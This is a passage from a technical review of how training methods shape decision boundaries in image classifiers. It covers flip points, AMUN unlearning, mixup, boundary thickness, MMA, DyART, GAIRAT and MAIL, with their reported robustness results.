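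About 52% of the customers were under 35. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary removed 70% of these younger customers from the training set, left the test set unchanged, and trained a new network. Its accuracy was 80.83%, and age was now the third most influential feature. To measure influence, they found each customer's closest flip point and used a matrix factorization to rank the features that contributed most to the changes needed to reach it. A separate analysis of the same changes showed that being younger counted against a prediction of "no default".

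To reduce this effect, they selected two groups from the training set:

- people labelled "default" whose closest flip point was older
- people labelled "no default" whose closest flip point was younger

For both groups, the nearest change of prediction involved treating youth as a sign of risk. These flip points were added to the training set, each with the label of the person it came from, and the network was retrained. Age then dropped to 11th in the ranking and was no longer significant in the first principal component. Accuracy was 80.9%.

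The accuracy result shows only that the repair did no visible harm. A gain of 0.07 percentage points would amount to 21 people even if all 30,000 customers were in the test set. The fall in the influence of age is more substantial, but age had ranked last before the removal, so the repair undid only part of the bias. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary do not report separate error rates for younger and older customers, so the classifier could still make more mistakes about one age group even though age matters less in the changes that lead to flip points.

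Each added flip point may also differ from the original person in features other than age, because the search looked for the closest flip point overall. The added points can therefore move the boundary along several features at once. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary warn that they "cannot rule out unintended consequences" of adding synthetic data. They rechecked the influential features and the principal components and found that the network had changed only with respect to age. That check would miss a change that affects a small group of customers, or one that appears in the predictions but not in the overall pattern of flip points.

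They also suggest giving flip points equal scores for both classes to fix a boundary in a chosen place, but report no experiment with these labels. The method would suit cases where the correct boundary is known, such as an income limit set by law. If the existing boundary is in the wrong place, equal labels on its flip points would help keep it there.

### The network's own wrong label

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary warn that mislabelled flip points can distort a boundary and reduce accuracy. *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) nevertheless gives near-boundary points the wrong label deliberately, as a method of machine unlearning. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a model, for example because a privacy law requires it. The surest way to do this is to retrain from scratch without those examples, but that takes a lot of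 computation.

A network retrained in this way treats the forgotten images like any others it has never seen. It still classifies most of them correctly, but with less confidence than its training images. AMUN tries to produce the same drop in confidence in three steps:

1. Attack each image to be forgotten with PGD, starting from a small Euclidean budget and doubling it until the prediction changes.
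2. Label the resulting adversarial example with the wrong class that the network predicts for it.
3. Train the network for ten more epochs on these examples and the original images with their correct labels, together with the rest of the training data if it is available.

The original image and its adversarial example are very similar but have different labels. To fit both, the network has to change its prediction over a short distance, which makes it less confident about the original. In the worked example, giving A's boundary point B's label moved the line past A. A straight line can't shift in just one place, but a network can bend its boundary near the image, and the correctly labelled original helps keep the boundary from passing it.

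Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested AMUN on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They chose a random 10% of the training images to be forgotten, then ran a membership inference attack, which predicts whether an image was in the training set. The attack's score is the chance that it ranks a forgotten image above a test image as a likely training image, so 50% is no better than guessing. All figures in the table are percentages.

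| Method | Rest of training data used | Accuracy on forgotten images | Accuracy on test images | Attack score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retraining from scratch | Yes | 94.49 | 94.33 | 50.00 |
| AMUN | Yes | 95.45 | 93.45 | 50.18 |
| AMUN | No | 94.28 | 91.67 | 52.24 |
| Original images with an attack's wrong labels | Yes | 99.14 | 93.04 | 57.85 |

With the rest of the data, AMUN comes close to full retraining. The method in the last row uses an attack only to choose a wrong label, then attaches that label to the unchanged image. It became much worse when half of the training set had to be forgotten, with a test accuracy of 50.16% compared with 92.39% for AMUN.

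### Does the change stay local?

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues argue that AMUN preserves accuracy because its adversarial examples are very close to the forgotten images, which keeps the change in the boundary local. To test which part of the method matters, they trained the network further on several alternative sets and followed its test accuracy over 20 epochs. The alternatives were:

- the adversarial images with a different wrong label
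- the original images with the adversarial label
- the original images with a different wrong label
- randomly changed images, as far from the originals as the adversarial ones, with the adversarial label

The network kept the most test accuracy when it was trained on the adversarial images with the labels it already predicted for them. The advantage was greatest when every label in the training set was wrong, and the network was still fairly accurate.

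But this experiment does not show that closeness is the reason. The randomly changed images were equally close to the originals and had the same labels, yet training on them did more damage. The network would usually still give these images their original class, so fitting their new labels requires a larger change to the network than fitting the adversarial labels, which already match its predictions.

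Another test in the same paper suggests that closeness does not protect accuracy. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues replaced PGD with a version of the faster FGSM attack, whose adversarial examples were usually much farther from the originals. Test accuracy was slightly higher in three of the four settings (93.87% instead of 93.45% in the main one), but fell from 92.39% to 89.41% in the fourth. Forgetting was less effective in all four, so closeness does seem to matter for lowering the network's confidence on the chosen images.

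Adversarial examples taken from other networks give a further clue about labels, because the network being changed does not always make the same wrong prediction on them. Using these examples lowered test accuracy in every setting. The largest fall, from 89.43% to 83.61%, came when half of the training set had to be forgotten and the other half was unavailable.

Wrong labels on adversarial images may also contain useful information. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) repeats an earlier experiment in which an attack changes every training image, and each changed image is labelled with the class the attack aimed for. A new network trained only on these images still classifies a meaningful share of ordinary test images correctly. The usual explanation is that the attack adds faint patterns that help predict the other class, even though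 people don't notice them. If so, AMUN's labels are less wrong than they look, because they match patterns the network can use.

The mathematical argument for AMUN covers a simpler case. For one forgotten example and a single gradient step, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove that

$$\|\theta' - \theta_u\|^2 \le \|\theta_o - \theta_u\|^2 + \frac{2}{\beta}(L\delta - C)$$

$\theta_o$ is the original weights, $\theta'$ is the weights after the step, and $\theta_u$ is the weights from retraining without the example. δ is the distance from the example to its adversarial version, L limits how quickly the model's output can change with its input, and β limits how quickly the gradient can change with the weights. C is larger when the adversarial example fools the original model badly and also fools the retrained one. A smaller δ gives a tighter limit on how far $\theta'$ can be from the ideal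 weights, $\theta_u$.

The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which is not true of deep networks. It also concerns the weights, not where the boundary moves. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes AMUN, concludes from the proof that the method should work better on models whose output changes slowly, and with adversarial examples that also fool the retrained model.

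Showing directly that unlearning moves the boundary only near the forgotten images would require measuring the boundary there and elsewhere, before and after unlearning. Test accuracy can miss changes elsewhere, because the boundary can move much closer to an image without changing the image's predicted class. Such a change could matter for robustness, since ordinary networks already have boundaries very close to most images. The comparisons of AMUN with other methods include clean accuracy and resistance to membership attacks, but not robust accuracy.

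### A separate class for adversarial examples

Standard adversarial training gives an adversarial image of a cat the label "cat", so one region has to cover both ordinary cat images and slightly altered ones. Levi and Kontorovich (2024), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, argue that this makes the boundary too complicated and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. They double the number of classes by adding an adversarial version of each one, such as "adversarial cat" for "cat".

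The network has two classes for each original class, such as "cat" and "adversarial cat". During training, PGD changes each image to make the network predict a randomly chosen class other than the image's own two. The changed image gets the adversarial label of its original class, and the network trains on the ordinary and adversarial images together. To classify a new image, the network takes the larger of the two probabilities for each original class and picks the original class with the highest result, so an image that crosses from "cat" to "adversarial cat" still counts as a cat.

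Training pushes "adversarial cat" away from the dog classes but doesn't require ordinary and adversarial cats to share the same features. The final boundary between cats and dogs separates the two cat classes, taken together, from the two dog classes.

Levi and Kontorovich give a theoretical reason why doubling the classes could help. The number of examples needed to learn a class depends on the complexity of the boundaries the learner can draw, measured by the VC dimension, V. Their bound on the gap between training error and error on new data grows with $\sqrt{(V + \ln(k/\delta))/n}$ for k classes and n examples, where δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. If each class is the union of two parts with half the complexity, the expression becomes $\sqrt{(V/2 + \ln(2k/\delta))/n}$. Halving V can lower the bound considerably, while doubling the number of classes raises it only slightly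 because that number is inside a logarithm.

They present this as an argument for plausibility. VC dimension has little practical use for networks with very many weights. The argument also assumes that the attacker fixes the method of changing images before seeing any data, whereas PGD adapts to the network throughout training.

The experiments limited perturbations to 8/255 in the maximum norm. They used a WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a smaller ResNet-18 for SVHN. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

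| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.43 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 85.10 | 54.46 | 51.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate adversarial classes | 95.01 | 54.61 | 40.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 79.30 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 56.73 | 28.45 | 24.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | Separate adversarial classes | 75.18 | 27.22 | 18.17 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 96.85 | 0 | 0 |
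| SVHN | Adversarial | 89.90 | 49.45 | 45.25 |
| SVHN | Separate adversarial classes | 96.86 | 49.31 | 40.49 |

On CIFAR-10, using separate classes gives clean accuracy 9.9 points higher than standard adversarial training, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 11.4 points lower. Evaluation with PGD misses this drop, so the method appears to recover nearly all the lost clean accuracy without reducing robustness. Levi and Kontorovich say they want a useful amount of robustness for applications where clean accuracy must stay high, rather than the highest robust accuracy.

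Robust accuracy drops 14.5 points, from 54.61% under PGD to 40.08% under AutoAttack, compared with 2.9 points for adversarial training. Levi and Kontorovich suggest that the new classes learn to recognize the particular kind of adversarial example that PGD makes. They found no sign of numerical problems when they changed how the attack combined the paired classes or restarted it several times. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.31% when the attack did not use the rule for combining classes, and 40.08% when it had full access to that rule.

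Giving adversarial examples more weight in the loss raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. At one tenth of the default weight, clean accuracy was 96.81% and robust accuracy was 18.40%. At eight times the default weight, they were 92.56% and 45.91%. Training began to fail beyond a weight of ten.

Whether this trade is better than the alternatives depends on how clean and robust accuracy are combined. On the combined score that Levi and Kontorovich report, separate classes do best, with 0.710 compared with 0.685 for Generalist, a method that trains separate networks for clean and adversarial images and merges their weights. The harmonic mean of clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy reverses the order, with 56% for separate classes, 64% for standard adversarial training and 67% for Generalist. Generalist had a clean accuracy of 91.03% and a robust accuracy of 52.91%, so it kept much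 of the clean accuracy without giving up robustness.

Part of the result comes from other training techniques. Averaging the network's weights over training and hiding random patches of the images together added 2.21 points of clean accuracy and 3.55 points of robust accuracy. The method has a clearer advantage on images with ordinary damage, such as blur, noise or snow. On a damaged version of CIFAR-10, its accuracy was on average 7.96 points higher than the next best robust method's.

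### Mixed labels and the thickness of a boundary

Mixup labels each blend of two images in the proportions of the mix, such as "70% cat, 30% dog". The midpoint gets the same equal label as a flip point, but it need not lie on the current boundary. Mixup therefore moves the boundary towards the midpoint, and it also trains how quickly the network's confidence changes as the blend approaches that point.

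Yang and colleagues measure this second effect as boundary thickness. They take a training image $x_r$, which the network assigns to class i, and an adversarial example $x_s$, which it assigns to class j. They then measure how much of the straight path between the two has a probability gap within a chosen range:

$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x_r - x_s\| \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < p_i(x(t)) - p_j(x(t)) < \beta\}\,dt\right]$$

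The point x(t) moves along the path as t goes from 0 to 1, and the indicator **1** equals one wherever the gap lies between α and β. Averaging over many images gives the thickness. In the main measurements, α is 0 and β is 0.75, so thickness is the distance over which class i's lead grows from 0 to 75 percentage points.

For a two-class linear classifier, the boundary's thickness is the difference between the scores at the two ends of the range, divided by the length of the weight vector. In the worked example, a gap of 0.75 corresponds to a score of ln 7, or 1.95, and the weight vector has length 5, so the thickness is 1.95/5 = 0.39. If the range runs from one edge of a support vector machine's empty strip to the other, the thickness is the full width of the strip.

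Thickness is different from distance to the boundary. Multiplying the example's score by ten leaves every distance unchanged but reduces the thickness to 0.039. The step that labeled A's boundary point the same as A moved A farther from the boundary but reduced the thickness to 0.32, because it made the weight vector longer. Scaling down a network's logits thickens its boundary without changing any predictions. Thickness alone therefore cannot make a network robust, although it may be a useful sign of how training has shaped it.

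In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that boundaries were thickest with mixup, thinner with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and thinnest with neither. Accuracy on damaged images was also highest with mixup and lowest with neither. In adversarial training, they varied five other settings, including the learning rate and how early training stopped. Networks with thicker boundaries tended to have higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller gap between training and test images. Thickness distinguished these networks better than an estimate of their average margin did.

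They also repeated the experiment with adversarial images that were all mislabelled, using four source networks with different training settings. New networks trained on these images were less accurate on ordinary images when the source network had a thicker boundary. Yang and colleagues conclude that networks with thicker boundaries rely less on the faint patterns that make networks vulnerable. If this is right, AMUN's wrong labels might do more damage when the original network has a thick boundary, but none of these studies tested this.

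Yang and colleagues prove that if a two-class model fits every possible mixup blend perfectly, it maximizes the smallest thickness found among probability ranges of a fixed width. Such a model's probability changes at a constant rate along the line between any two images of different classes, so ranges of equal width cover equal distances. A perfect fit is a strong assumption, because if the lines between two pairs of images cross at different proportions, the same blend would need two different labels.

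Noisy mixup, the paper's own method, sometimes replaces one of the two images with random noise. The noise belongs to an extra class called "NONE", so a blend might be labelled half cat and half NONE. This extends the gradual change in confidence into parts of the input space that contain no real images. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 networks. The "transferred" attack uses adversarial examples made on another network, and PGD attacks the network directly.

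| Dataset | Training | Clean | Damaged images | Transferred attack, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup | 96.0 | 78.5 | 46.3 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noisy mixup | 94.4 | 83.6 | 78.0 | 11.7 | 25.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup | 78.3 | 51.3 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noisy mixup | 72.2 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 1.5 | 6.7 |

Noisy mixup helps against transferred attacks and, on CIFAR-10, damaged images, but it gives little protection against a direct attack. Its accuracy under PGD was only 11.7% and varied by 3.3 points between runs, and the comparison includes no AutoAttack result. Standard adversarial training reached 54.46% under PGD in Levi and Kontorovich's experiments, although with a larger network. On CIFAR-100, noisy mixup lowered clean accuracy by 6.1 points and raised accuracy on damaged images by only 1.2 points.

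Chen and colleagues argue that adversarial training calls for abrupt changes in confidence, which conflicts with the case for gradual ones. However, the evidence comes from different kinds of training. Mixup and noisy mixup thickened boundaries in networks trained without attacks, and mainly made them more robust to damaged images and transferred attacks. Yang and colleagues found that thicker boundaries went with higher robust accuracy in adversarial training, but they thickened the boundaries by regularizing the network and stopping training earlier, without mixing labels.

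## How does adversarial training use distance to the boundary?

Standard adversarial training gives every image the same perturbation budget, wherever the image lies relative to the boundary. For training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it looks for network weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(x_i + \delta_i, y_i; \theta)$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimum trains the network on the inputs the attack finds. This objective does not include distance to the boundary. In the earlier example, point A is 0.40 from the line, so an attack with a budget of 0.1 stops well short of the boundary, and one with a budget of 1 ends far beyond it.

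Researchers have used distance to the boundary in adversarial training to set a separate perturbation budget for each image, to control which way the boundary moves, and to give images near the boundary more weight in the loss. Early tests of these methods looked good, but later tests with AutoAttack showed that several of them leave a network less robust than standard adversarial training does.

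### A separate budget for each image

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, argue that any single budget is wrong for many images. If it is too small the network lacks robustness, and if it is too large the network loses accuracy. Their method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, sets each image's budget to its current distance from the boundary. For correctly classified images, it tries to reduce the sum of

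$$\max\{0,\; d_{\max} - d(x_i)\}$$

so each distance should grow until it reaches the cap $d_{\max}$. The obstacle is that $d(x_i)$ is the result of a search, and it isn't obvious how to differentiate a search with respect to the network's weights.

Ding and colleagues show that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point is enough to move the boundary away from the image. Let r be the distance travelled from A straight towards the line. The score along this path is 2 − 5r, which reaches zero at r = 0.40. Suppose a training step raises the score at that point from 0 to 0.2. The point is now inside A's region. Every point closer to A was already inside and stays there if the step is small enough, so the boundary must have moved away. If the new score is 2.2 − 5r, for example, it reaches zero at r = 0.44. The proof assumes that the image has only one nearest boundary point and that the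 step is small.

Lowering the loss at any other point gives no such guarantee. With a budget of 1, the attack on A ends where the score is −3. If a training step changes the score along the path to 1 − 3.5r, the score at the attacked point rises to −2.5, as intended, but the crossing moves closer to A, from 0.40 to 0.29. Ding and colleagues prove the general result for a loss equal to the negative logit margin. Standard adversarial training raises a lower bound on an image's distance to the boundary when the budget is smaller than that distance, but only an upper bound when the budget is larger.

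In practice, MMA finds the budget for a correctly classified image as follows:

1. Run PGD with the budget stored when the image last came up.
2. Keep the direction of the resulting change and discard its length.
3. Bisect along that direction to find the boundary, looking between the image and the PGD example if the prediction changed, and farther out if it did not.
4. Store the distance to the crossing as the new budget. If it is below $d_{\max}$, train on the crossing point with the image's original label.

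If A's stored budget is 1, PGD moves the input to (1.4, 0.7), bisection moves it back to (1.76, 1.18), and the new budget is 0.40, the distance from A to that point. If the boundary is curved, the stored distance can still be longer than the shortest distance from A to the boundary.

MMA training gives a misclassified image no perturbation budget and trains on it unchanged. Ding and colleagues define an image's margin as the length of the shortest change that makes the prediction wrong, which is zero if the prediction is already wrong. A small change in the weights usually leaves it at zero, so there is no margin to enlarge until the classifier gets the image right. Standard adversarial training also perturbs misclassified images and trains on the results, which are usually deeper inside the wrong region.

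The final loss also includes the unperturbed version of every correctly classified image, weighted at one third, with its boundary point weighted at two thirds. Ding and colleagues added this term because, without it, the loss around the images became so flat that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

### Did the margins grow?

To check that MMA behaves as the theory predicts, Ding and colleagues used a 1,000-step attack to estimate the Euclidean distances of 500 CIFAR-10 training images from the boundary after every epoch. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images were less than 0.05 from the boundary under standard adversarial training with a budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% under MMA. Standard adversarial training also pushed some images farther away than its budget required. Misclassified images count as having a distance of zero, so a difference in training accuracy may explain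 part of the gap between the two methods.

A second experiment supports the argument about oversized budgets. Standard adversarial training with a maximum-norm budget of 24/255 reached a clean accuracy of only 10.90%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. When Ding and colleagues raised the budget gradually from zero to 24/255 over 50 epochs, clean accuracy reached 58.36%.

The robustness results were also encouraging at first. Ding and colleagues attacked each CIFAR-10 image with PGD from ten random starts and with adversarial examples made on 31 other networks, and counted the image as robust only if it withstood all 320 attacks. Against perturbations of up to 8/255, MMA with a cap of 32/255 was robust on 47.18% of images, compared with 46.47% for standard adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. Against perturbations of up to 16/255, MMA was robust on 18.91% and standard training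 on 12.33%. Their clean accuracy was about the same (84.36% and 85.14%). A gradient-free attack found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed, but they ran it on only 100 images.

This advantage disappeared under AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues trained models with both methods themselves and tested them at five budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. MMA was less robust than standard adversarial training at every budget. At 8/255 it scored 44.02%, more than nine points lower.

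### How fast the boundary moves relative to an image

A training step can move the boundary away from one image and towards another, as it did with A and B. Xu and colleagues worked out how to measure the boundary's movement relative to each image separately.

Write m(x, θ) for the logit margin, and let $\hat x(t)$ be the boundary point nearest to an image x at time t in training. They treat training as continuous, so that the weights change at a rate θ′. The nearest boundary point always stays on the boundary, which means that $m(\hat x(t), \theta(t)) = 0$ at all times. Differentiating this equation with respect to time gives

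$$\nabla_x m \cdot \hat x' + \nabla_\theta m \cdot \theta' = 0$$

with both gradients taken at $\hat x$. In words, if a change in the weights raises the logit margin at the boundary point, the point has to move to where the margin is still zero.

The shortest path from x meets the boundary at a right angle, so the direction from x to $\hat x$ is $-\nabla_x m / \|\nabla_x m\|$. The boundary's speed relative to x is the part of $\hat x'$ in that direction. Substituting from the equation above gives

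$$s = -\frac{\nabla_x m \cdot \hat x'}{\|\nabla_x m\|} = \frac{\nabla_\theta m \cdot \theta'}{\|\nabla_x m\|}$$

A positive speed means the boundary is moving away. For distances in the maximum norm, the formula is the same except that the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates.

We can apply the formula to the earlier training step, which used A's boundary point with A's label and changed the two weights and the constant by 0.88, 0.59 and 0.5. At that point, (1.76, 1.18), the gradient of the score with respect to the weights and constant is (1.76, 1.18, 1), so the numerator is 2.745. Dividing by 5 gives a speed of 0.55. The same calculation for B gives −0.51, so the boundary moves away from A and approaches B almost as quickly.

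### Standard adversarial training moves the boundary both ways

Xu and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. They took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, and ran a single step of standard adversarial training on a batch of images. Then they measured how fast the boundary was moving toward or away from each correctly classified image in the batch. Among those less than 8/255 from the boundary, the boundary was moving toward 28.8% of them in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the step was computed from these images.

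The measurement uses FAB, the search for nearest boundary points described earlier, with 100 steps per image, and excludes the roughly 15% of points that fail a check of whether they are locally the nearest. It covers only one batch per network, but Xu and colleagues also followed a whole training run and found that the share fell during training but never reached zero. Over the same run, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images widened, so a smaller conflict on the training images evidently doesn't prevent overfitting.

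About 70% of the vulnerable images still gained distance from the boundary at each step examined, which is why standard adversarial training works at all. The speeds are on a relative scale, so the shares don't measure how much distance the other images lost.

### Rewarding distance directly

Xu and colleagues then designed a training method, DyART, to reduce the conflict. Its loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i h(R_i), \qquad h(R) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R} & \text{if } R < r_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

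The first term is the ordinary loss on unperturbed images. In the second, $R_i$ is the distance from a correctly classified image to an approximate boundary, and λ sets how much robustness counts. Images farther away than $r_0$ drop out of the second term, so training does not waste effort on them. The speed formula supplies the gradient that training needs. Each image pushes the weights in the direction

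$$e^{-\alpha R_i}\,\frac{\nabla_\theta m}{\|\nabla_x m\|}$$

The factor $e^{-\alpha R}$ is larger for smaller distances, so when two images pull the boundary in opposite directions, the closer one has more influence. The divisor corrects for slope, because a small change in the weights moves the boundary a long way where the score is nearly flat.

Finding the nearest boundary point at every step would be too slow, because FAB needs a gradient for every class. DyART therefore replaces the score of the strongest rival with a smooth combination of all the rivals' scores:

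$$z_y(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{k \ne y} e^{\beta z_k(x)}$$

The soft boundary is the set of points where this expression equals zero. Following it takes one gradient per step, regardless of the number of classes. The smooth combination is never lower than the highest score among the other classes, so the soft boundary is never farther from the image than the real one. Moving the soft boundary to a given distance from the image therefore guarantees that the real boundary is at least that far away.

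The approximation is close if β is large. On the soft boundary, the correct class can lead by at most ln(K − 1)/β, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and the setting β = 5, this limit is 0.44. MMA uses the same smoothing with β = 1, which allows a lead of up to 2.2, so some of the "boundary points" it trains on may be well short of the boundary.

DyART takes 20 search steps per image and discards the roughly 5% of points that fail a quick check. It begins with ten epochs of ordinary training because the distance is defined only for images the network classifies correctly. Even with the soft boundary, one training step on a batch of 128 images took 1,171 milliseconds in Xu and colleagues' measurements, compared with 531 for standard adversarial training and 46 for ordinary training.

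The method reduced the conflict. In the network that started from ordinary training, the boundary moved closer to 15.3% of the images within 4/255 of it, compared with 29.2% when standard adversarial training took the same step. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 54.69%, compared with 53.20% for standard adversarial training, and clean accuracy was almost unchanged. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in many more classes, robust accuracy was 18.02%, compared with 16.46%, and clean accuracy was 1.6 points higher.

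The reason for this gain is less clear. Xu and colleagues attribute it partly to the priority for small distances, but that priority is very mild at α = 3, the setting they chose for CIFAR-10. An image 16/255 from the boundary still has 83% of the influence of an image right next to it. Setting α to zero, which removes the priority, gave 54.78% at 8/255, the same as with α = 3 within the variation between runs. At 16/255, the version without priority did slightly better (21.55% against 20.79%), but its clean accuracy was slightly lower.

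Giving the images nearest the boundary a stronger priority (α = 8, with the other settings unchanged) raised accuracy by about 0.8 points on clean images and 0.6 points at 2/255, but lowered it at budgets of 8/255 and above. Concentrating on those images moves the boundary slightly away from them, at the expense of images that needed protection against larger changes.

### Counting attack steps

GAIRAT is the best-known method that changes the weights of training images. In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) base the method on an argument about network capacity. Large networks fit their ordinary training images perfectly, but the ones they trained adversarially for 100 epochs still misclassified many of the attacked images. They reason that if a network cannot fit every attacked image, training should concentrate on those near the boundary.

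They also argue that in adversarial training, the loss doesn't by itself give more influence to images near the boundary. In ordinary training it does, because those images have a larger loss. An adversarially trained network learns to keep the loss low on whatever the attack produces, so the size of the loss indicates less reliably which images matter.

GAIRAT estimates distance by counting. It attacks each image with PGD for K steps, usually ten, and counts the steps κ at which the network still gives the correct class. The loss on the attacked image then has the weight

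$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

divided by the sum of the weights in the batch. The constant λ here shifts the curve and has nothing to do with the λ in DyART. With K = 10 and λ = 0, the weights before division are:

| Steps before the prediction changes | Weight |
|---:|---:|
| 0 (already misclassified) | 0.99995 |
| 3 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.02 |
| 10 (never changes) | 0.00005 |

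An image that is already misclassified thus gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that withstands the whole attack, so GAIRAT in effect stops training on the safe images. It weights all images equally at first (for 30 epochs in one experiment) because step counts mean little in an untrained network.

In the first results, GAIRAT raised the accuracy of a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack from 46.73% to 53.76% at the end of training, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. At the best point during training, accuracy under attack rose from 51.96% to 57.81%. GAIRAT also seemed to reduce overfitting, since its robust accuracy was higher on test images and lower on training images.

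### A stronger attack on the same network

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) changed PGD only by multiplying the network's logits by ten before computing the loss that guides the attack. This changes neither the network's predictions nor the attack's budget, so any adversarial example the modified attack finds is as valid as one from ordinary PGD.

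The abstract of their report gives the fall in GAIRAT's accuracy as from 55% to 44%. The detailed figures, in per cent, are these:

| Training | 20-step PGD, as first reported | PGD with logits multiplied by ten |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73 | 52.61 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79 | 68.63 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 |

Friendly adversarial training is a variant that stops the attack soon after the prediction changes. The table's two columns do not always come from the same trained network, so differences within a row are only approximate. But Hitaj and colleagues also tested each network with its logits multiplied by a range of values from 0.01 to 100. Multiplying by ten made the attack stronger only against GAIRAT, while the attack on the other two networks was strongest with the logits unchanged.

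They call this gradient masking, which means the network has become harder to attack by following gradients without becoming harder to fool. They say rescaling the loss biased the network towards some images and made it sensitive to the scale of the logits. Giving PGD 200 small steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so the usual warning sign of gradient masking was missing.

The formula for the attack's gradient suggests how this could happen. With $p_k$ for the probability of class k, it is

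$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y)$$

PGD pushes the image towards all the wrong classes, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0, its closest rival 0.9, and eight other classes 0.5 each. The rival has only 16% of the wrong classes' total probability, so most of the push is towards classes that are farther behind. Multiplying the logits by ten gives 10, 9 and 5 and raises the rival's share to 87%, so the attack now moves the image towards the nearest part of the boundary.

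Logits may well be bunched together like this in a GAIRAT network. Once an image withstands the whole attack, its weight is nearly zero, so training does little to increase the correct class's lead. The network would then appear robust to ordinary PGD even though the boundary was still close. This is an inference from the weights and the response to scaling, since Hitaj and colleagues did not report how the logits were distributed.

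Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GAIRAT does not withstand all attacks equally well, but argue that nobody can expect training against one attack to protect against every other. Standard adversarial training also uses PGD, however, and doesn't show the same large drop in robustness. Hitaj and colleagues suspected that GAIRAT would do badly against AutoAttack but did not test it. Xu and colleagues later did, and found that GAIRAT's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 38.16%, 15 points below standard adversarial training.

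### A smoother measure of vulnerability

GAIRAT might have failed because it measured distance badly. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) finds two faults in step counts. A ten-step attack can give only eleven different counts, and the highest one covers both safe images and vulnerable ones on which the attack failed. Counts also depend on the path the attack takes. In one example, PGD made no progress after its 14th step and had still not changed the prediction after 50, so the image got the highest possible count, as if it were safe. A version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step length fooled the network at about the 15th step.

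Their method, MAIL, uses the network's probabilities instead. The probabilistic margin of an image is

$$\mathrm{PM} = p_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x)$$

which runs from −1 for a confident error to 1 for a confident correct answer. At point A, it is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Wang and colleagues compute it on either the original image or the attacked one. The weight is then

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM} - \beta)}}$$

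again divided so that the weights in a batch have a fixed total. Here β sets where the weight begins to fall and γ sets how steeply. As in GAIRAT, misclassified images get the most weight, however far they are from the boundary.

MAIL's weights vary much less than GAIRAT's. At Xu and colleagues' settings (γ = 1 and β = −1.5), the most vulnerable image has at most about five times the weight of the safest. When they combined MAIL with TRADES, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 50.14%, which is 12 points higher than GAIRAT's but lower than the 54.28% for TRADES without reweighting.

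Xu and colleagues blame the measure, but the measure probably explains only part of the problem, because the logit margin tracked distance fairly well in most of the robust networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested. A probabilistic margin differs slightly from a logit margin, but it should be a reasonable guide to distance in many such networks. Giving near-boundary images extra weight may therefore do little good even when the images are well chosen. This would also fit the result of removing DyART's priority for small distances.

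### Adding the point where the attack succeeds

Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, use near-boundary points for a different purpose. They study two remedies for the overfitting that comes with long adversarial training. Such remedies tend to reduce accuracy on clean images. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalizes predictions that depart from it, which discourages overconfidence. Weight perturbation shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss on images it already fits well, then trains with the shifted weights.

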